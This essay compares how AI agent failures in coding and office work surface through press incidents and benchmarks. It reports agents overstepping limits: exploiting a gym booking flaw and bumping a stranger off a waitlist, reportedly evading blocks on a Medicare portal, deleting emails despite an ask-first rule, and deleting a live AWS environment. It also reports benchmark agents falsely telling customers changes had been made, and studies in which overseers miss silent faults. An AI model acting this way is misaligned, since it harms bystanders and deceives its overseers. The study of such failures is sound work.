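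The gym case from the summer of 2026 is a clearer example. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) summarises a report by ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster. A man identified only as Andrew asked OpenClaw, a personal assistant running on a Claude model, to book gym classes. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved places months earlier than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It removed the person at the top of the list, which put Andrew third. When he told it to undo this, it said it couldn't.

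Andrew found out because the agent told him. According to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, the agent wrote that it had "tested this" on the person in first place and that the removal had gone through. If it had reported only that he was now third, he would probably have been pleased. The person who lost the place could have seen that it was gone, but not that someone else's assistant was responsible.

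The evidence for this is Andrew's account and his exchange with the agent. ACS reports that many readers were sceptical because he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. The day after the ABC report, ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, published advice based on the case. Officials evidently took the case seriously, but ASD attributes the facts to ABC News, so its advice does not independently confirm them.

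Andrew, whom AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026) calls a technology professional, could discuss the flaw with the agent and have it write a warning to the software's maker. Talking about the episode also carried little risk for him. Telling a story about a surprisingly capable agent may make people who work in AI seem interesting, and OpenClaw's creator called the episode "pretty fun".

The case of the agent that entered an Australian government website is better known but less relevant to ordinary use. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page dates it to 18 June 2026. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines and reportedly got past repeated blocks on a portal for Medicare statistics. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), published when the government announced the case in September, reported that the agent accessed public and non-public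 files. Officials knew of no access to personal information. The database lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer, so no customer was using the agent.

It is also unclear what the agent did wrong. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived copies of the site's code sent visitors to an area that required no login. The agent may have just gone where the site directed it. OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend, but did not specify them, and neither side released the agent's logs. Outsiders could examine the claim only because a public archive had kept the site's code, and they could not do the same for a bank's customer portal.

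Martin also describes research by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce that linked other intrusions in the same period to OpenAI's agents. These agents used real attack techniques while trying to collect ordinary data. OpenAI replied that much of this overlapped with cases it was already investigating, that it was prioritizing the most serious ones, and that the review would take months. OpenAI therefore knows of more browsing failures than the public does, and the milder ones, such as agents spamming websites, are the least likely to become public soon.

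Press reports have also forced such disclosures. Fortune (2026) describes how OpenAI agents overran a German wiki, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters published the story.

### An inbox and fifteen years of photos

The best-known failure in office work happened to Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta. In February 2026, she connected OpenClaw to her email and told it to check with her before acting. It started deleting messages anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Her post about this on X had close to 10 million views within two weeks, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

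Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked as intended. Her real inbox was so large that the session's text exceeded what the model could process at once. The agent then compressed the earlier part of the session, a step called context compaction, and lost the instruction to ask first. Before the failure, Yue had also deleted every passage she could find in the agent's instruction files that told it to be proactive, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

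Few office workers could have traced the loss to a compressed instruction. Yue also admitted publicly to a "rookie mistake", which is easier for a research director to do than for a temporary worker.

Even in such a famous case, the amount of damage is unclear. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that it "tried" to delete them. Ahmed quotes a researcher who told a conference audience that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. All three versions appear to come from Yue's own posts. Someone using such entries to compare the severity of coding and office failures could get quite different results depending on the catalogue.

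The two catalogues also differ in speed. The OECD's entry is dated 23 February, the day of the event, while the AIID created its record almost four months later, on 18 June. A count made from the AIID that spring would have missed the most talked-about office failure of the year. Shaffer Shane and colleagues complain that incident databases can take months to add a report.

The AIID has a similar record for Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Nick Davidov, a technology investor, was using it to organise his wife's desktop when it allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. The photos belonged to the whole family, but the person running the agent worked in technology. The record has only one report.

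Both failures are mass deletions, like most of the coding failures in the same database. Clearing an inbox and tidying a desktop are closer to computer maintenance than to routine office work, where one would expect mistakes such as a wrong total in a monthly report. The loss is also obvious as soon as someone looks. A survey of office staff could count the wrong totals they had caught, but not the ones they had passed on to their managers.

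### Two outages at Amazon

In December 2025, a service of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, went down after engineers let an agent called Kiro make changes. Amazon sells Kiro as a coding tool, but here it was working on a running system. The outage is a coding failure if incidents are classified by product, but an operations failure if they are classified by task.

The *Financial Times* broke the story on 20 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the *Financial Times* report.

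| | *Financial Times* | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour outage, mainly affecting China | A brief interruption to one service in one of 39 regions |
| Immediate cause | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer's role had the wrong access settings |
| Role of AI | Central | A coincidence |
| Other events | At least one more in recent months | No second event affected AWS |

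The two accounts contradict each other less than their tone suggests. The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and it could have been down for 13 hours without many people caring. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but says Kiro was not to blame because any tool with the same access could have done the same. But an agent that deletes something nobody wanted deleted has failed, even if a person gave it too much access.

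This could change if we knew whether the engineer approved the deletion. Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. If the engineer approved the deletion, most of the fault is theirs, but if the broad permissions let Kiro act without asking, much more of it lies with the agent and the way Amazon had set it up. Amazon has the session log, which would presumably settle this.

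The dispute over a second event is similar. The Decoder reports that Amazon had told the newspaper the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the second incident happened in a part of the company outside AWS. A spokesperson confirmed only the cost-management outage to Reuters.

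Amazon has an obvious interest in its version of events, since it sells Kiro and had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use it every week. The anonymous employees may have had their own reasons to dislike that goal. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but this is only an assurance, because nobody had counted the mistakes made with and without them.

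Amazon said in its rebuttal that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, although people who use Cost Explorer manage cloud accounts and are mostly technical. AWS never published its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Without the four insiders, there would have been no public record of an AI agent's involvement.

The problem became obvious to the public three months later, in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). One of them blocked checkout, account access and prices for millions of customers over six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. In one incident that week, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki.

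Shoppers could see that the website was down but could not know that an agent had been involved, so their complaints would not have produced a record of an AI failure. The connection came from internal documents that mentioned a "trend of incidents" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon again disagreed, saying in a correction quoted in The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that the cause was unrelated to AI.

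A catalogue could reasonably include or omit this incident, because it is debatable whether it was an agent failure. The agent gave bad advice and a person acted on it, so it resembles the Air Canada case more than the Kiro one. Editors might record several AI-related outages if they relied on the early press coverage, but none if they relied on Amazon's correction.

### Who was running the agent

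| Case | Who ran the agent | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's refund | The airline | The customer went to a tribunal |
| Cursor's login policy | The software company | Users posted on Reddit and Hacker News |
| Operator's purchase | A technology columnist | The columnist reported it |
| Gym waiting list | An employee of an AI company | The user spoke to ABC News |
| Medicare statistics | OpenAI | The Australian government announced it |
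| Deleted emails | A research director at Meta | The user posted on X |
| Deleted family photos | A technology investor | One report reached the AIID |
| AWS cost service | Amazon's engineers | Insiders spoke to the *Financial Times* |
| Amazon's shopping website | Amazon's engineers | The press obtained internal documents |

The Medicare case is the exception to the proposed pattern. OpenAI notified the Australian government, and the prime minister made the failure public. Researchers and journalists examined it in detail, mostly after the announcement.

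Eight of the nine cases fit the pattern, but this is weak support for it, because most things that become widely known involve a journalist at some point. Evidence against it would be a shopper or a clerk with no connection to technology who got a failure on record without much help. Moffatt comes close. The ruling doesn't mention Moffatt's occupation, but the case required no technical skill, and the tribunal's fees came to $125. The error reached the tribunal because Moffatt persisted, not because the tribunal was looking for chatbot errors, and the ruling came 15 months after the conversation.

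The pattern should also be described by who ran the agent rather than who was harmed. In all four cases where a private individual ran the agent, that person had a professional connection to technology. In the gym, photo and deleted-email cases, the person worked in technology and knew what the agent had done. Fowler, in the fourth case, wrote about technology for a living. The victims in the gym and photo cases included a stranger and a family.

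This could reflect who uses such agents as much as who reports their failures. Suppose that 30% of the people running personal agents worked in technology, roughly the share of Claude's regular users with computing jobs, and that everyone was equally likely to report a failure. The chance that all four cases would involve technology people would then be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. But the true share may be higher, because ACS describes OpenClaw's early users as tech-savvy and the category here includes an investor and a columnist. If it were 80%, the chance would be about 41%, and the pattern would need no special explanation. The technology press is also more likely to notice its own readers, so the four cases are far from a random sample.

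In the other five cases, a company ran the agent, and publicity depended much less on technical skill. Air Canada admitted its chatbot's error to one customer a year before the ruling. About two months passed between the AWS outage and the first press report, and about three between the Medicare incident and the government's announcement. Only Cursor's false policy became public immediately, because the bot had sent it to people who could compare their experiences in public.

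The AWS outage is the most informative of these cases about coding agents. It involved a coding product, an engineer and customers who manage cloud accounts, yet it stayed private until insiders talked to a reporter. If coding failures are easier to report, that is probably true for individuals and small firms that run agents on their own machines and are free to post about the failures.

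## Tests that compare coding with other work

Press cases can't show whether support agents fail more often than coding agents, because nobody counted the conversations and runs that went well. A benchmark avoids this problem because researchers run an agent on a fixed set of tasks, keep the logs and score every run. A failure counts whether or not a user would have noticed it, blamed the agent or told anyone, so the results don't depend on which failures become public.

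Scoring can still miss failures. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested agents on simulated business transactions for Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. In one run, an agent put through a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed the checks, and only the customer's loyalty points (310 instead of 155) revealed the mistake. For four of the systems, grading only the reply would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points. A fair comparison of coding with other work therefore has to score both equally thoroughly, and few studies come close to doing so.

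### Seven departments in one simulated firm

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *TheAgentCompany*. They simulated a small software company with internal websites for code, documents, project plans and chat, and used a language model to play the agent's coworkers. They gave agents 175 tasks from seven departments. In one finance task, the agent has to fill in a form using the company's accounts and ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. An agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every checkpoint. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model helps grade 51 of the tasks.

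The earliest results are now history, but a later version of the paper includes models from 2025:

| Department | Tasks | Success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 69 | 38% | 30% |
| Project management | 28 | 39% | 43% |
| Personnel | 29 | 34% | 28% |
| Administration | 15 | 13% | 13% |
| Data science | 14 | 14% | 14% |
| Finance | 12 | 8% | 0% |
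| Other | 8 | 13% | 13% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that agents did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, which many people would find easier. But both models did slightly better at project management than at software engineering, and their results on personnel tasks were not much lower. Gemini completed 38% of the software tasks and 25% of all the others (27 of 106). The 95% confidence interval for that 12-point gap runs from about −2 to 26 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

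Xu and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because AI companies concentrate on coding, which has well-known benchmarks and plentiful public code, while administrative and financial records are mostly private. One agent also got stuck on many tasks because it couldn't close a welcome pop-up on the document-sharing site. Gemini completed only 13% of the 70 tasks that used that site. Some of the apparent weakness at office work is therefore difficulty operating websites, which an agent with a direct connection to the documents might not have.

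### The same agent on code and on flight bookings

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Most of the benchmarks had their own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, but the researchers also built one general-purpose scaffold and used it for both coding and customer service. The coding test was 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real bugs in GitHub projects. The customer-service test was 50 airline tasks from tau-bench, in which a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight.

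Fourteen model configurations attempted both the coding tasks and the airline tasks. A model that ran with two levels of reasoning counts as two configurations. The average success rate was 17% on the coding tasks and 31% on the airline tasks, and 13 of the 14 configurations did better on the airline tasks, which suggests that coding agents fail more often.

The result reverses with a scaffold designed for coding. Thirteen of the same configurations also ran the coding tasks with SWE-Agent and averaged 42%, compared with their 30% average on the airline tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini with low reasoning went from 6% to 54% on the same 50 coding tasks.

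People who use coding agents normally have specialised software, so the 42% is closer to real use. But companies also build specialised support agents, and the airline agent in this comparison was a general one. Kapoor and colleagues also tested a specialised airline agent, but had to discard the results after finding in the logs that its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website has newer scores, the best of which are 72% for the coding tasks, 56% for the airline tasks and 42% for Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. The team has since paused adding new models, and the best entries in all three use models from 2025. The scores are also unstable. Claude Opus 4.1 with SWE-Agent scores 54% in the paper and 68% on the website, a change about as large as the difference between the coding and airline scores.

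### Why the runs failed

Some failed runs are not the agent's fault. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of three benchmarks for obstacles such as a crashing browser or a missing file. They found at least one obstacle in 56% of the failed runs on AssistantBench, which tests web research, and in 44% and 40% of the failed runs on two tests of scientific programming. Only 2% of the successful runs on AssistantBench had one.

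In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had people read 170 failed runs step by step, which took more than 20 minutes per run on average. For each run, the readers identified the first mistake the agent never recovered from. The table gives the most informative causes as shares of the failed runs in each setting.

| Cause | Customer service (39 runs) | Cloud incidents (42) | Web and file tasks (44) | Mixed (45) |
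|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the result of an action | 21% | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| Did not follow instructions or the plan | 21% | 24% | 18% | 33% |
| Lacked information from the user | 33% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocked by safety rules or access limits | 0% | 0% | 21% | 2% |

The mixed group includes software development alongside mathematics, web tasks and other work, so none of the columns covers only coding. Because Barke and colleagues started from failed runs, their shares are not failure rates.

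Even so, the third row matters for comparisons with coding, because missing information caused a third of the customer-service failures. SWE-bench gives the agent a written description of the fault at the start, whereas a tau-bench customer reveals what they want bit by bit. A coding agent that had to get the same description from an impatient user would presumably fail more often too. Part of the difference between coding and customer-service results in such tests may therefore come from how the agent receives the task.

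### Newer results outside software

Agents have improved quickly at office work. According to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the best agent in March 2024 completed 43% of the benchmark's 690 tasks, and the best in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, completed 98%. The share of tasks with harmful side effects, such as an email sent to the wrong person, fell from 26% to 1.9%.

Agents still fail often on harder tests. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 64.0%. GPT-6 Sol was second at 61.3%, but its rate fell to 40.0% when it had to succeed at a task in three repeated runs. The lower rate would matter more to someone who relies on an agent every day.

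Banerjee and colleagues' benchmark is the most useful of the new ones for comparing kinds of work, because it applies one method to nine business domains. Earlier tests, such as CRMArena-Pro, mostly graded whether an agent gave the correct answer, while this one also checks what the agent did to the records. The 16 systems tested completed between 64% and 84% of the 555 tasks. The average completion rate was 90% for onboarding, 77% for travel and 56% for customer support, and every system did worse at customer support than overall.

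The same systems, scored the same way, failed 4.5 times as often at customer support as at onboarding (44% against 10%). In the simulated software company, by contrast, Gemini failed only 1.2 times as often on other tasks as on software tasks. Work other than coding is too varied for a single failure rate to mean much.

An agent can break a rule while completing a task, or fail to complete it without doing harm. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, counted these outcomes separately. They gave 19 models 41 ordinary business requests, most with a trap in them, such as a customer's false claim that the company had already approved a credit. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 47% were correct, 40% contained a violation and 13% were harmless but wrong or incomplete. An agent that does little work has few chances to break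 a rule. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, had one of the lowest violation rates, at 23%, but only 30 of its 122 answered runs were correct.

The most common violation was a false claim, which occurred in 13% of the answered runs. Typically, the system refused a change and the agent told the customer the change had been made. Tang and colleagues found a similar-looking rate of misreports in coding logs, but Sadon and colleagues provoked false claims by having the system refuse changes.

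The riskiest kind of work also differs by model. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs on refunds and orders, and 12 in 36 runs involving confidential information or misleading documents. Claude Opus 5.5 had 12 violations in the 18 refund and order runs, and 3 in the other 36.

### Why scores from different tests can't be ranked

The result of comparing the best coding score with the best office score depends almost entirely on which tests are chosen. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a coding benchmark, the best agent passes 58% of its runs. Compared with the 98% on WorkBench, an office benchmark, this makes agents seem to fail 21 times as often at coding as at office work. But Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95.5% on CORE-Bench, a test of scientific programming. If that score is compared with the 64.0% on *BizAgentBench*, agents seem to fail 8 times as often at business work as at programming.

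The designers of a benchmark choose how hard it is. *FrontierCS 2* removes a research paper's main contribution from its software and tests whether agents can match the deleted code, a task very different from ordinary programming. When WorkBench was created, the best agent failed more than half of its tasks. Researchers tend to replace a test once agents have mastered it, so a low score may only mean that the test is new.

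Benchmarks also differ in how they score work. *ShellBench* (2026) reviews seven benchmarks of professional work. One awards points for checkpoints, another relies on experts choosing between the agent's work and a professional's without knowing which is which, and a third checks the final state of 47 simulated apps. The same work could get three different scores. Scoring errors can matter even more. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench when graded automatically and 95.5% when Princeton University graded it by hand, so about four-fifths of the apparent failures were grading errors.

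Tau-bench, the best-known customer-service test, has similar problems. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, notes that the original still contains impossible tasks despite revisions, and that its method of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. Newer variants change the simulated customers. *$\tau$-Emotion-Bench* (2026) gives them emotions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 44% in retail and 17% in telecoms on its measure, which requires success in all three attempts, so neither figure is comparable with a coding score from a single attempt.

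### From success rates to a catalogue's coding share

Test results from a single study can still help to interpret an incident catalogue. Take Gemini 2.5 Pro in the simulated company. It failed 43 of 69 software tasks (62.3%) and 79 of 106 other tasks (74.5%), so its failure rate in software was 0.84 times its failure rate elsewhere. In the AI Incident Database, 14 of the 23 failures in ordinary use involved coding agents, or 61%. Comparing the two requires four assumptions:

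1. Half of all agent runs are coding. This borrows coding's share of tool calls in Anthropic's sample, because the share of runs is unknown.
2. The ratio of failure rates is the same in real use, and with today's models, as it was in the test.
3. The test's software tasks correspond to what the count of the catalogue treated as coding.
4. Failed tasks are the same sort of event as the failures in the catalogue.

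With equal use, there would be 0.84 coding failures for every other failure, so coding would account for 46% of failures. If all failures were equally likely to become records, about 10 or 11 of the 23 records would involve coding. To get 14, a coding failure must be more likely to become a record, by a factor of

$$\frac{14/9}{0.84} \approx 1.9$$

This is not strong evidence of easier reporting. With only 23 records, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 4.2, and that ignores the uncertainty in the test results. The assumptions also matter a great deal:

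| Change to the calculation | Coding's reporting advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| Data science counts as coding in the test | 1.7 |
| Coding is 30% of runs, not half | 4.3 |
| Records classified by task, not by product (8 of 23 are coding) | 0.6 |

Whether coding failures look over-reported or under-reported depends on the third assumption, because they look under-reported if records are classified by task. The test sorts its work by task, which favours the 0.6 figure, but some of its software tasks involve launching servers, which was classified as operations work in the count by task.

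High failure rates also hide differences between kinds of work. If agents fail 62% of coding tasks, they can't fail other tasks more than 1.6 times as often, because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. Today's agents complete far more of such tasks. If they failed 2% of coding tasks and 8% of office tasks, they would fail office tasks four times as often. Rerunning the same 175 tasks with current models would therefore be more useful than another benchmark.

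The fourth assumption is the least plausible. Most of the coding incidents in the catalogue are deletions, whereas a typical failure in the test is an unfinished task, such as a half-completed form, which journalists would not report. One agent in the simulated company couldn't find the right colleague in the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. This is much closer to an incident, but the main measure counts it the same as giving up. A better calculation would count harmful side effects in both kinds of work, as WorkBench does for office work. Few tests make this possible. *ShellBench* reviews seven professional benchmarks, and only one includes a safety component.

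### Invented tasks and simulated customers

Coding tests can draw on real work, such as the GitHub issues that SWE-bench uses for its tasks. Office work has no similar public store, so researchers usually have to invent the tasks. Twenty computer science students, software engineers and project managers created the simulated company's tasks, largely by thinking about what such jobs involve. They favoured tasks with clear goals. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) criticises these tasks for covering finance only cursorily. That seems fair, given that there are 12 finance tasks and none of the 20 people was an accountant.

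The customers are usually invented too. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5 mini to play them. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build other agents, acknowledges that its simulated clients have fixed requirements, while real clients disagree with each other and change their minds. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared people with simulated customers on 165 tau-bench tasks and found that the two behave differently. It is unclear whether using simulated customers raises or lowers agents' scores. Real customers may confuse an agent more, but they may also correct a mistake that a simulated customer would accept. SWE-bench has no simulated user, so its scores don't have this source of error.

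### The supply of tests

Researchers have also built many more tests for programming than its share of the workforce would justify. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to American occupations. Computer and mathematical work dominated the matches, although it accounts for 7.6% of employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the matches and law for 0.3%, even though most of the work in both is digital.

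The matching may exaggerate the imbalance, because one task can belong to several fields and almost any agent task involves a computer. Only eight of the 43 benchmarks are for software engineering, and they supplied a quarter of the sampled tasks, which is still more than three times 7.6%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since researchers prefer tasks they can describe clearly and check automatically. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, while two managers may disagree about whether a plan is good. The imbalance could either reduce or increase the number of coding failures in the public record. If AI companies train their models to do well on coding benchmarks, coding agents should fail less often in real use. But more tests also expose more coding failures, some of which become public.

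The same preference for easy scoring affects tests of office work. Checking whether an agent sent the right invoice is much easier than checking whether it gave a manager good advice or handled a complaint tactfully. Wang and colleagues found that work involving other people gets very little coverage, although it is part of most jobs. Agents may be worse at this work than at sending invoices, since companies can't easily train them on tasks that are hard to score. If so, the available tests understate how often agents fail outside software.

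## Who notices when an agent fails

A benchmark can catch a failure that no user would have spotted, but in ordinary use somebody has to notice a failure before it can be reported. In experiments, programmers miss many failures that don't produce an error message. The experiments therefore give only partial support to the claims that an agent's work is easier to check in software than elsewhere and that developers are more skilled at checking. People who assume that developers notice failures better than everyone else often rely on both claims, and on a third, that the person harmed can see what the agent did.

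### Failures without a warning

Software comes with checks that other work lacks. A developer can run tests, compare the files before and after the agent's changes, and review the version history. An email may go out before anyone rereads it, and a customer who gets a wrong answer often has nothing to compare it with.

A test catches only the faults it was written to detect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that an automatic check caught, and in the last two it had a silent fault that the check missed. One task, for example, was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example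 might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants readily spotted faults when a check failed and a comment explained why, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent fault survived, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Laziness explains little of this, since participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks. But in 23 tasks they only did something generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others they produced output that showed the fault, but they didn't realise what it meant.

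Suspicion seemed to help participants find faults. The share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results for the first three tasks, although practice may also have contributed. The 39% figure depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted. Participants fixed 8% on the hardest task and 75% on the billing task. Developers working on their own projects have more at stake, but they also have far more code to check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research in this area for relying on artificial checking tasks, and that criticism applies to this study.

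*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar studies of Magentic-UI, a browsing agent that shows its steps and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the last study, each participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary display and the same number with a new display designed to make errors easier to find. The new display mainly made people more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

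These technology workers therefore caught 54% of the wrong browsing answers, while the programmers fixed 39% of the silent faults in code. The comparison favours the browsing study because its participants were asked directly whether each answer was correct, so guessing would have caught about half of the wrong ones. The programmers had to think to check the code and then repair it. Still, the results don't suggest that an agent's mistakes are easy to see in code when nothing crashes, so software's advantage seems to come mostly from its warnings.

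A record of the agent's steps can even mislead users. In the first Magentic-UI study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

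The failures that are hardest to notice may also be the worst. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) had 73 experienced users rate written examples of 23 kinds of failure. Users expected the kinds they considered more serious to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). These ratings are opinions about scenarios, not measurements of what people catch. They also seem to conflict with the incident catalogues, where a typical serious failure is an obvious one, such as a deleted database. One explanation is that the catalogues contain only the serious failures that somebody noticed.

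### How much skill helps

In the experiment with planted faults, beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the exact figures are unreliable, but the trend is plausible. Even the advanced group missed or failed to fix six of 14 silent faults. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

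This suggests that subject knowledge matters more than knowledge of agents. If so, an accountant may be better than a developer at spotting an agent's mistake in a company's accounts, and developers may have little advantage outside software.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has by far the most data on people without coding backgrounds. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts, inferred each user's occupation where it could, and judged whether the session had succeeded. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations were verified successes, compared with 29% for everyone else. A verified success required firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. On a looser measure, which also counted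 partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%.

A failure that nobody notices can look like a success in a transcript, so the five-point gap in verified success between software and other occupations doesn't show that people from other professions are nearly as good at catching the agent's mistakes. Most of the surviving faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment would probably have counted as successes, since the code passed its checks and the user was satisfied. Nobody knows what share of verified successes hide a missed fault, but if 10% did in software occupations and 25% did in other occupations, the true success rates would be about 31% and 22%, a gap of nine points.

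Anthropic also rated how much users appeared to know about the task, regardless of their job. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without getting any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Novices who give up have probably noticed that something is wrong, but they would struggle to describe it in a useful report. The rating depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so some of the difference between novices and experts comes from how expertise was measured.

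Once people know that an agent has failed, they still have to work out why. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, tested this with 10 software developers and 10 people in jobs such as product management and design. Each participant looked at three failures by a coding agent: one with only the raw log, one with an explanation from a chatbot as well, and one with a structured report from a system that Joshi had built. The scores for identifying the root cause were:

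| Information | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 42% | 18% |
| Log and chatbot's explanation | 68% | 52% |
| Joshi's report | 89% | 76% |

Each figure comes from ten people looking at one failure each. The spread of scores that Joshi reports implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 37 points for the 24-point gap on raw logs. The gap is probably real for these failures, but they came from one GPT-4 agent doing short programming exercises. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its table lists one planning failure among 32, but its discussion puts planning failures at 43.8%.

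The non-technical group did slightly better with a chatbot's explanation than the developers did with the log alone (52% against 42%). That difference could easily be due to chance, but both groups improved a lot with help. If an office worker can paste a log into a chatbot and ask what went wrong, a lack of technical skill may become less of an obstacle to reporting a failure. The office worker would still need to have the log and suspect a failure.

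People new to agents often don't realize when one has failed. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 first-time users plan holidays, make slides or budget a sum of money with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Fourteen of them ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't notice that anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. The study didn't include developers for comparison, and they might have missed the same failures.

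Experts in the subject can also miss an agent's errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person running three X-ray experiments with a team of agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of these agents. The rest would not necessarily have gone unnoticed, because other agents often found problems first by reading code and logs. The person was more useful for checking whether the results made physical sense.

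### Approvals and interruptions

Usage data show how closely developers watch their agents, but not how much they notice. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before each action. Anthropic found that new users had switched to automatic approval of all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

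That may be right, but users don't interrupt only when they notice a failure. In 32% of cases the user interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. If new and experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, experienced users add context or correct Claude in about 3 turns in 100, and new users in fewer than 2. People also step in before anything has gone wrong. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users of browsing agents who took over to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo.

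Counting interruptions also misses much of what people notice. A new user who reviews every action can refuse a bad one without it counting as an interruption. Many developers object only after the agent has finished, which helps explain why pushback is so common in the public *SWE-chat* logs. The experienced users may also differ from the new ones in more than experience, since people who found the agent frustrating had probably left long before session 750.

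A more direct test suggests that people approve dangerous actions without reading them. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reproduces a chart caption that describes the testers as developers, so a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the approvals.

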